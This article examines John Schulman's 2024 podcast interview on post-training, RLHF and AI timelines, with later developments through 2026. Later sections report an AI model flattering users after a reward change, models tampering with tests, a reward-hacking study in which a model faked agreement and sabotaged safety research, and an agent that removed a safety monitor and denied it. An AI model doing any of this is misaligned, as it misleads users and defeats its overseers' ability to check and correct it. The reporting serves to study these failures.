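# John Schulman's 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast: post-training, timelines and coordinated caution

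## The interview and John Schulman's role at OpenAI

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) is an interview with a cofounder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It came out on 15 May 2024 and runs for an hour and thirty-five minutes. At the time, Schulman led the company's post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him how post-training works, how capable the models might become over the next few years, and what OpenAI and its competitors would do if very capable systems arrived sooner than expected.

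Patel divided the recording into seven chapters. The first, seventeen minutes long, covers the main stages of training and what future models may be able to do. The next three cover what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived early (twelve minutes), teaching models to reason (ten) and the history of ChatGPT (eleven). The fifth, nine minutes long, starts with what makes a good researcher and soon turns to whether progress had stalled since GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. The sixth, about fourteen minutes long, covers keeping people in charge once AI could run whole firms. The last and longest covers the health of machine-learning research, the odd prose style of chatbots, the people OpenAI hires to rate answers, and how easily a rival could copy its methods. The years in the episode's title and in one chapter heading come from Patel rather than Schulman.

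Neither man defines AGI. The term roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions differ. In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, Schulman defined it as AI that can "match or exceed human abilities in basically every area", then complained that the term had become vague. When he helped found OpenAI, AI systems were so narrow that everyone understood what the term meant, but GPT-4 was already beyond people in many ways and well short of them in others. News reports from the week of the podcast used a looser definition, AI that does as well as people or better on *most* tasks. A system could meet that definition years before it met Schulman's, so the meaning of an answer about "AGI next year" depends on which definition it assumes.

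### From robots to language models

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience, but switched to electrical engineering and computer science after working in the roboticist Pieter Abbeel's laboratory. One of his projects there was getting a two-armed robot, the PR2, to tie knots, with surgical stitching in mind. He told Manke that he came to think the methods of the day would never do anything sophisticated, because each demonstration took so much separate engineering. Other researchers were then getting good results in computer vision from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Schulman wondered how to apply it to robots, and settled on reinforcement learning.

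In reinforcement learning, a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct action in advance, so the method suits knot-tying and later proved suitable for answering questions that have many acceptable answers. Training can be unstable because a neural network that learns too much from one lucky batch of attempts can start behaving badly, and its next batch of experience then comes from that bad behaviour.

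Schulman's best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a simple guard against this. For each action in a batch, PPO compares the network's probability of choosing it after the update with the probability before. Once the ratio of the two moves outside a narrow band around one (twenty per cent either way is a common setting), training stops rewarding further change in the same direction, so the network learns in small steps. Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in 2017, and the company later used it in training ChatGPT.

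Schulman cofounded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before he finished his doctorate. He told Manke that he was drawn to a place where people could talk about AGI at a time when doing so "seemed crazy". He believed in training large models on large amounts of text, but GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did not convince him that language models would revolutionise everything. GPT-3 did, and he then shifted his own work and his team's to language models.

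Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT, began as safety research. OpenAI's safety team wanted models to do what people want, and had been training systems on human judgements instead of a programmed score, first on Atari games and simulated robots and then on summarising text. Schulman thought the approach was promising and, in his words, decided to "jump on the bandwagon".

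In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel introduces Schulman as the leader of post-training and of the creation of ChatGPT. A biography at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, instead says he co-led the post-training team from 2022 to 2024.

### The road to ChatGPT

ChatGPT, like every such assistant, began with a base model. Engineers make a base model by training a neural network to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of web pages and code. The trained model continues whatever text it is given. If the text is half a news story, the model produces something like the other half. It may well follow a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

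Early users had to work around this by writing elaborate prompts, usually with some examples, so that the natural continuation would be the answer they wanted. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's first remedy was instruction-following models, which were base models given some further training so that they would answer a plainly worded question. These became the next generation of models after GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to outside programmers.

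Google had also published papers on two chatbots, Meena and then LaMDA. Schulman remembered them as very good at conversation, but mainly for fun. They took on a persona and kept it up, and a programmer wouldn't go to them for help with code.

Schulman came to chat through WebGPT, a project on answering questions with the help of a web browser. After the first version, the team saw that the next one should be conversational, because people tend to have follow-up questions and sometimes the sensible reply to an ambiguous question is to ask what they meant. They built it on GPT-3.5, which had finished training at the beginning of 2022, and quickly found that it was good at helping with code. Browsing became less interesting because the model could already answer so much without it.

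GPT-4, a stronger model, finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's first assistants based on it came from the instruction-following effort, the company's flagship work in reinforcement learning. They occasionally produced something amazing, but they often invented facts and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Everyone was still excited about them, and for a while people forgot about chat, which Schulman calls an "alternative branch". His team kept working on chat and eventually mixed the instruction and chat data to get the best of both.

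The chat models had one clear advantage, because people could say what they were supposed to do. An instruction-following model had to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", and Schulman thinks this task confused both the model and the people who wrote and judged its training examples. If the text is the first half of an angry letter to a landlord, for example, a helpful completion might finish the letter, tone it down, or break off to give advice about tenancy law. Labellers could reasonably choose differently, and the model would then be trained on inconsistent examples. In a chat, the labeller only has to decide how a helpful robot would reply to the letter, and people already have an intuition about that. Schulman says that this shared picture of the assistant gave the model a much more coherent personality and made it much easier to get sensible behaviour from it reliably.

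It was also better at recognising its own limits. One thing that excited Schulman during the work was that fairly straightforward methods could greatly reduce blatant fabrication, though not eliminate it. Many people had thought such fabrication was a basic flaw of language models.

Few people expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Schulman told Manke that the team had given the chat model to 30 or 40 friends and family, who liked it, but "no one really raved about it". Nobody inside OpenAI was that excited either, since they already had GPT-4. ChatGPT's success after its public release in November 2022 surprised him. He attributed it to ease of use, slightly fewer fabrications than people were used to, and users showing one another what it could do. All of this is Schulman's own recollection, and he led the project, so it may not be fully reliable. But the two interviews, about a year apart, are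 consistent, and a founder trying to make the company look good would be unlikely to describe its most famous product as a neglected side project built on the weaker of two models.

Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with the tools OpenAI sold to the public. "Not exactly", Schulman said, but with GPT-3.5 to work on they could have come decently close. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble matching even good text if it might not have been able to produce that text itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds, with people editing the model's own attempts each time. OpenAI had released another instruction-following model a little before ChatGPT, and Schulman thought that adding a chat window would have brought it fairly close. That model was good at poetry, but worse than ChatGPT at facts and at knowing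 what it couldn't do. By his account, ChatGPT depended more on choosing a good task and repeating the rounds of editing and training than on any secret algorithm.

### May 2024 and after

Two departures from OpenAI around the time of its release gave the interview unexpected significance. On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day before the interview came out, OpenAI (2024) announced that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and, like Schulman, a co-founder, was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him. Jan Leike quit immediately afterwards with a post that read "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported the next morning. Sutskever and Leike together led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company had set up in July 2023. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team focused on the hardest case, AI that is smarter than its overseers. OpenAI had said it would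 devote a fifth of the computing power it then had to the effort.

By Friday OpenAI had dissolved the team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) reported that the company described the change as integrating the group more deeply across its research, and that Schulman would become scientific lead for alignment. Leike gave a harsher account the same day, saying that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that Leike had disagreed with the company over its core priorities. In a post reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike gave Thursday as the last day in the job, so Leike was still OpenAI's head of alignment when the interview appeared.

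Schulman and Patel recorded the conversation before that week. In it, Schulman says OpenAI is about to release the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, which it published on 8 May. He was therefore still speaking as head of post-training, and his daily work was on current products. When Patel presses him on what OpenAI would do with an early AGI, he answers as a senior researcher thinking aloud, not as a head of alignment presenting a plan, though he took that job within days.

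Before the interview, Schulman had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed when it appeared on 30 May 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Schulman told Manke that year that misuse, such as scams, was already a concern, while an AI takeover was "quite unlikely to happen", though something to be very careful about. This is consistent with signing, since an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve priority. His reason for calling a takeover unlikely was that the models of 2023 learned only to produce a single message that a reader would approve of, and had no long-term goals. That reason may not hold for later models, since he told Patel a year later that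 he expected OpenAI to train models on long projects with many steps.

Schulman held the alignment post for less than three months. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, a rival company that Leike had already joined. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reported that he had spent almost nine years at OpenAI and wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. Schulman denied leaving because of a lack of support for alignment work, and wrote that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". His account is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint about computing power three months earlier. Support may have improved over the summer, or Schulman, a founder leaving on good terms, may have been gracious. The two men's public statements don't show which explanation is right.

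At Anthropic he worked on aligning language models and was interested in better written specifications of how they should behave. He stayed about five months. In February 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that Schulman was joining the startup of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, but could find no explanation for so short a stay at Anthropic. Later that month, Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) gave the company's name as Thinking Machines Lab and put its staff at about 30, with Schulman as chief scientist.

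He still had that title when he returned to the podcast on 11 September 2026 as one of three guests on *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Two months earlier, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees on controlling the speed of AI development, and his company, Thinking Machines Lab, had released its first model with downloadable weights, *Inkling* (2026).

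## How post-training shapes what a model does

Patel began by asking Schulman what pre-training creates and what post-training does to it. Schulman answered that a base model can take on almost any persona, and that post-training narrows it to one, an assistant that tries to be helpful. The goal of training also changes, from predicting text to writing things that people like and find useful.

### Prediction and calibration

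At each step of pre-training, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and its score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Suppose that after some phrase "yes" follows 70 per cent of the time and "no" the other 30. A model that puts 99 per cent on "yes" scores almost zero, the best possible, when "yes" comes, but −4.6 when "no" does, for an average of about −1.39. A model that puts 70 per cent on "yes" averages −0.61, and no other probability does better. Training therefore pushes the model towards probabilities that match the real frequencies, so that things it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, which is why Schulman calls base models "very calibrated".

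These are probabilities of what people write, though, and people write many false things. If most web pages that mention a myth repeat it, a well-calibrated model will give the myth a high probability. Schulman still thinks models have some grasp of what they know and don't know, and that they would invent facts more often without it.

### The InstructGPT recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, its early instruction-following models, from GPT-3. Schulman and Leike both co-wrote the paper.

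OpenAI's researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the right behaviour. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Next they built a reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the language model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, and for each pair its training tries to make this quantity small:

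`−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)`

Here the two r's are the scores of the answer the contractor preferred and of the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a contractor will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor does prefer it and 1.31 if not, and the larger loss makes training correct the scores more sharply. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters. The researchers therefore shifted all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

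Differences in people's tastes limit how accurate such predictions can be. The reward model predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would have. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73 per cent of the time. The model predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings it was trained on 72 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors about 70 per cent of the time.

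The last step was reinforcement learning with PPO, Schulman's algorithm. The language model received one of 31,000 prompts and wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended there. No person took part. Training pushed up the average of

`r − β log(π_new / π_start)`

where r is the reward model's score, π_new is the probability that the language model now gives to its answer, and π_start is the probability that it gave to the same answer before reinforcement learning began. The number β sets how much drifting away from the starting model costs. An answer that has become ten times as likely, for example, carries a penalty of 2.3β. Without the penalty, the language model might wander into odd kinds of text that the reward model has never seen and wrongly scores highly. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary pre-training text, because reinforcement learning alone had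 made the model worse at several standard tests, including translation from French.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples lowered that figure to 71 per cent. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing that isn't in the source text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The two training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used under 2 per cent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

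The contractors who judged these contests mostly came from the group that had supplied the training data, which might have biased the result. But contractors who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A harder problem is that 40 people represented everyone else. They were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed OpenAI's written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to this group's preferences, not to human values in general.

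### How far a little training goes

Patel asked for the strongest evidence that models carry what they learn in post-training over to new situations. Schulman's first example was that a model OpenAI fine-tunes only on English conversations also behaves well in Spanish and usually answers Spanish questions in Spanish. Ouyang and colleagues saw much the same thing with InstructGPT, whose training data were over 96 per cent English. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. InstructGPT sometimes answered foreign-language requests in English, as Schulman also recalls. This evidence is informal, since the researchers chose the prompts they showed and didn't measure how often the skill carried over.

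Schulman's other example came from early work on ChatGPT. The model would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, though it could do neither, because it was playing the part of an assistant and assistants do such things. His team wrote "something like 30" examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. Even mixed into all the other training data, these were enough to stop the false claims, including claims about many abilities that the examples hadn't covered.

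Thirty examples are too few to teach a network what email is, so the base model had probably already learned from its training text what software can and can't do. The examples then selected which of many possible characters it should play. Schulman describes the Spanish case in similar terms, saying that the model picks up "the right, helpful persona". He also says that training a reward model for helpfulness without any science or programming data still produces fairly sensible behaviour in those subjects. If this is right, post-training mostly selects among abilities that pre-training has already produced, and a small mistake in post-training could spread as widely as a small correction.

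Selection can still make a big difference to users. Patel said that the current GPT-4 had an Elo score about a hundred points above the original's, and Schulman credited most of the gain to post-training. Elo ratings come from chess. For chatbots, they summarise many contests in which people choose the better of two answers, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of

`1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64`

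or 64 per cent. The curve is the same as the reward model's, in different units, with one point of reward worth about 174 points of Elo. By this measure, InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate over GPT-3 would be a lead of about 300 points. Schulman put the GPT-4 gain down to better data, more data, more rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data, and changes in what OpenAI asked its labellers to record. But an Elo score measures what people prefer, so part of the gain may have come from a more pleasing manner and not from better thinking.

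### Why chatbots sound alike

Patel complained that chatbots had the same formal, dull way of writing, with a fondness for bullet points and the word "delve". Schulman wasn't sure how much of this came from choices in training and how much from what people really want. People do like bullet points, he said, and often like big dumps of information. He also suspected some accidental copying between companies. A labeller whom a company hires to write an answer may paste the question into a favourite chatbot and hand in the result, and the company then trains its own model on a rival's prose. (He had caught himself using "delve", and wondered whether he had picked it up from the model.)

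Discussing the length of responses, Schulman pointed out that labellers usually judge one message at a time. A short answer that offers to say more, or a clarifying question, looks incomplete beside an answer that covers every possibility, even if the shorter reply would have led to a better conversation. The speed at which text appears may also affect the length people prefer, since readers who have to wait for each word want the model to get to the point, while those who get the whole text at once can skim.

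InstructGPT had a related fault. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain things. They suspected that the contractors had therefore rewarded hedging, and that the reward model had learned to score it highly. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the instructions and retraining.

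### Writing the preferences down

A large collection of comparisons captures tastes that people would struggle to put into words, but Schulman guessed that a document could convey most of them, because large models have already learned the moral ideas and styles it has to choose among. OpenAI's attempt at such a document is the Model Spec, which he said covers four classes of stakeholder: the user, the developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models, OpenAI itself, which doesn't want legal trouble, and the rest of humanity. He said the model might one day be a fifth, but "we're not there yet". When the stakeholders' wishes conflict, the rough rule is to do what the user and developer ask unless it harms other people. Schulman wanted models to be "an extension of people's will" and not to impose OpenAI's opinions.

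OpenAI has since turned this into a ranking of instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which the company's hard rules come first. Developers and users can't override these rules, but they can override the defaults that rank below them. A hard rule applies when a user asks for help with a bomb, while a user who asks the model to insult them for fun is changing a default. People who are neither developers nor users give the model no instructions, so their interests are represented mainly through the hard rules. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own initiative, which is close to what Schulman said in 2024.

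The document has kept changing. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This was an old weakness. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT had offered several theories. OpenAI made a larger revision on 29 October 2026, dropping most of its rules on style and reorganising the rest around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). The model should now work out what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

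In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the change was smaller than it looked. Mowshowitz found the chain of command basically intact and welcomed a new section that tells the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, but regretted that the rule on controlling side effects had moved down to a level where users can override it. The new text also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it will fail people in situations they didn't foresee.

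### Is a model that seeks approval safe?

Schulman repeated to Patel the reason he had given Manke for doubting an AI takeover, which was that models only seek approval for a single message. He said the way OpenAI trained models with RLHF "does feel very safe" because the model isn't concerned with anything else in the world.

He then turned to a standard worry about more capable AI, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain power or resources first, since these help with nearly everything. Power would then be an instrumental goal, one pursued for the sake of another. Schulman conceded that a model which takes many steps with tools might do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its result, but he found it hard to imagine why it would want to take over the world before writing a Flask app, a small web application in Python. He allowed that bad behaviour might well emerge as an instrumental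 goal if the assignment were something like "make money".

The first part of this argument is fairly strong for the training that Ouyang and colleagues describe. Each episode ends after one prompt and one answer, so a model can't earn a higher score by acquiring resources for later. But the argument leaves out that the score only measures whether people (or a reward model standing in for them) like the answer, and people can like answers that are bad for them.

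OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

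The GPT-4o episode is hard to reconcile with "very safe". The model did what Schulman had described, producing messages that pleased people, and that was the problem. The episode doesn't contradict his narrower claim, since a flattering chatbot isn't trying to gain power. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, so the thumbs-up reward may have been only part of the cause.

The claim about coding depends on the words "well specified". Soon after the interview, Mowshowitz objected that Schulman was too quick to dismiss the danger of an AI going beyond the intended scope of a limited task, though he gave Schulman credit for the "make money" exception. The objection seems right. A request for a web app describes what the app should do, but rarely lists everything the model should leave alone while building it. If the reward comes from passing automatic tests, the model can earn it by writing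 good code or by tampering with the tests. Neither requires taking over the world, but the user would not have wanted the model to tamper with the tests.

When a model gets a high score without doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. In November 2025 a group at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have wider effects. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from the company's own training, chosen because cheating would work on them. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as faking agreement with its developers' aims and trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in chats, but not reliably when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Because the researchers set up the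 conditions for cheating, the experiment shows that bad behaviour can spread this way, but not how often it does in normal training.

This looks like a harmful version of what happened with Schulman's 30 examples. A few lessons about email and taxis taught the model to be modest about its abilities in general, and lessons in cheating seem to have taught it something general about what sort of assistant it was. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. So a model rewarded only for a finished piece of code may still come to care about other things, and Schulman's argument depends on it not doing so. By October 2026, as Constantin notes, OpenAI was reporting that one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

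## What Schulman expected AI to do, and when

Schulman's forecasts start from a weakness of 2024 models, which could usually manage a single step but lost track during long tasks. Patel put their limit at about five minutes of coherent work. Schulman thought much of this was due to training, since most of the data showed models doing one step at a time. He expected OpenAI to use long-horizon RL, which is reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as a whole coding project. He thought there were plenty of easy gains because the area was so new.

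### Why models lose the thread

A model can become much more useful without getting much better at any single step, because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the project. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If it notices and fixes half its mistakes, only one step in 200 ruins the project, and the chance rises to 0.995^100, or 61 per cent. The longest task it can finish half the time also doubles, from 69 steps to 138.

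Schulman expected models to get better both at carrying out the steps of a long project and at recovering from mistakes. He expected training on long projects to help whether the score depended on the finished product or on each step. He thought recovery might need very little extra data, because any large and varied dataset contains a few examples of it, and a strong model can generalise from a couple of examples where a weak one needs a lot of data for each skill. This is what he meant by models becoming more sample efficient. He offered a "sketchy" explanation of why size helps: a bigger network runs more small computations in parallel, so there is a better chance that one of them happens to be right and is strengthened by training.

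Patel asked whether moving from tasks of an hour to tasks of a week and then a month would take ten times the computing power each time. Schulman agreed that longer tasks would cost more to train, but didn't expect "a really clean scaling law". People seem to use the same mental machinery to plan for next month and for the next decade. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number that makes distant rewards count for less. If the factor is 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 per cent of an immediate one, so it hardly affects learning, but a model that plans in words can write down a deadline months away. Schulman thought this ability might work over many timescales at once, in which case the length of task a model could handle might jump.

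Schulman didn't expect long-horizon RL to fix everything. Human experts might still have better taste and cope better with ambiguity, which matter a lot in research. Models would also run into "mundane barriers", such as software they couldn't operate or information they couldn't access, though he doubted these would last long. When Patel asked what would stop a coherent model from being as good as a human colleague, he admitted he couldn't say exactly.

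### The forecasts

Only three of his specific forecasts came with a period of his own.

| Subject | Schulman's words in May 2024 | Period implied |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Models could "carry out a whole coding project", "even in one or two years" | May 2025 to May 2026 |
| Post-training | "probably increasing the amount of compute we put into it" | None given |
| Reasoning | Practice in training and computation at the time of use: "the best results by combining these two things" | None given |
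| Learning on the job | "something that's missing from today's systems" | None given |
| An assistant that works on the user's screen | "I definitely expect things to move in that direction" | End of 2024 or 2025, as Patel suggested |
| AGI | "It could be two or three years instead" | May 2026 to May 2027 |
| Replacing Schulman's own job | "Maybe five years" | About May 2029 |

Patel supplied the years in the headings and the scenario in which AGI arrives the following year. Schulman said he didn't think that would happen, but that AGI could arrive in two or three years. He never gave that as the most likely date. His answer of "maybe five years" is closer to a forecast, because Patel had asked for his median, the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. But he gave that answer off the cuff, to the last question of a long interview, and didn't explain his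 reasons.

### Whole coding projects

The coding forecast is the easiest to check, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to what Patel and Schulman were discussing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

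GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she felt that was much too low. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

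The exact numbers are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert notes that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, and concludes that reward hacking inflates the results for long tasks. Still, even the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 would be a substantial piece of programming, and the result came within Schulman's two years.

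METR's results also show that the 99 per cent example is too simple, because it treats every failure as a random slip. If that were right, a model that failed a task once might well succeed on the next attempt. On tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from a lack of ability, which better luck or more persistence wouldn't fix. This fits Schulman's warning that coherence was only one of several weaknesses.

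The sudden jumps Schulman thought possible may have happened without showing up in averages. He returned to Patel's podcast in September 2026 with another guest, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten. O'Neill said that a model's success rate on a single task may leap from 0.5 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese account of the conversation by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI with little human help). Averaged over dozens of tasks, these leaps look like steady progress, so a smooth trend in time horizons doesn't rule out abrupt changes in particular abilities.

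Programming at OpenAI has changed much as Schulman expected. Chiang, summarising an interview with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that its coding agent, Codex, now does most of the coding there. The on-screen assistant exists too. In an advertisement in the September episode, Patel described a bot that notices when an editor posts a rough cut, opens the transcript on its own computer and suggests edits. The product is close to the "helpful colleague in the cloud" that Schulman imagined, though an advertisement isn't independent evidence of its quality.

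Real work is harder to hand over to AI than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear rules for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that popular charts exaggerate what models can do in practice. He compared projected METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of any employee's work. METR doesn't read it that way, and expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Its human testers are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and take longer than someone who knows the project.

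### Practice, thinking time and memory

Patel asked whether models would learn to reason by practising in training or by doing more computation when answering. Schulman said both, and was right within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more training and with more time to reason. Schulman had worked at OpenAI until August 2024, so he may have been describing work he knew about more than predicting.

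He was also right about the direction of post-training. He argued for spending more on it, saying that a model's own output was already better than most of the web and that it therefore made sense for the model to learn from its own thinking. He doubted that a shortage of text would halt progress soon, though he expected pre-training to change as the shortage got closer. By 2026 the line between pre-training and post-training had blurred. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra and the third guest in September, described an intermediate stage in which developers train models on large amounts of machine-written reasoning. Millidge estimated that this takes a model about 80 per cent of the way to where it ends up after reinforcement learning. A simple split between pre-training and post-training would therefore miss much of the computing that makes models reason well.

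AI models still mostly can't learn on the job. In 2024 they could learn from huge amounts of text in training, or from what a user gave them in a conversation, but they lost what they had learned from the user when the conversation ended. Schulman wanted something in between, which would update the model itself to some extent and give it some ability to notice and fill gaps in its knowledge. He thought very long inputs had made this less urgent, but that the need would become clear once models took on longer tasks.

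The problem has become clear, but the solution hasn't. O'Neill gave the example of Composer, a model that the coding company Cursor updates every five hours if the new version does better on internal tests. Doing this separately for each customer is harder. According to 张's account, O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates a model starts to lose abilities it learned earlier. Updates by reinforcement learning do less damage but also add little new knowledge. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, conceded in November that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

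### Could AI do Schulman's job?

In May 2024 Schulman's job was to do AI research and manage other researchers. AI now does much of the labour in such work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work. The company also said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI's wording refers to effort, so a day an agent spends on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that produces a finding.

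METR tried to measure what such effort achieves at Anthropic by spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the earlier period from March 2024 to October 2025. He thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

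That seems too confident a reading of the evidence. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning. Some acceleration is likely, but how much is uncertain.

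Kahn explains that OpenAI wants an automated researcher by 2028 that would set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The AI intern it already has works on tasks that people define. So by OpenAI's own account, AI hasn't yet taken over choosing research questions, the part of Schulman's job that depends most on taste.

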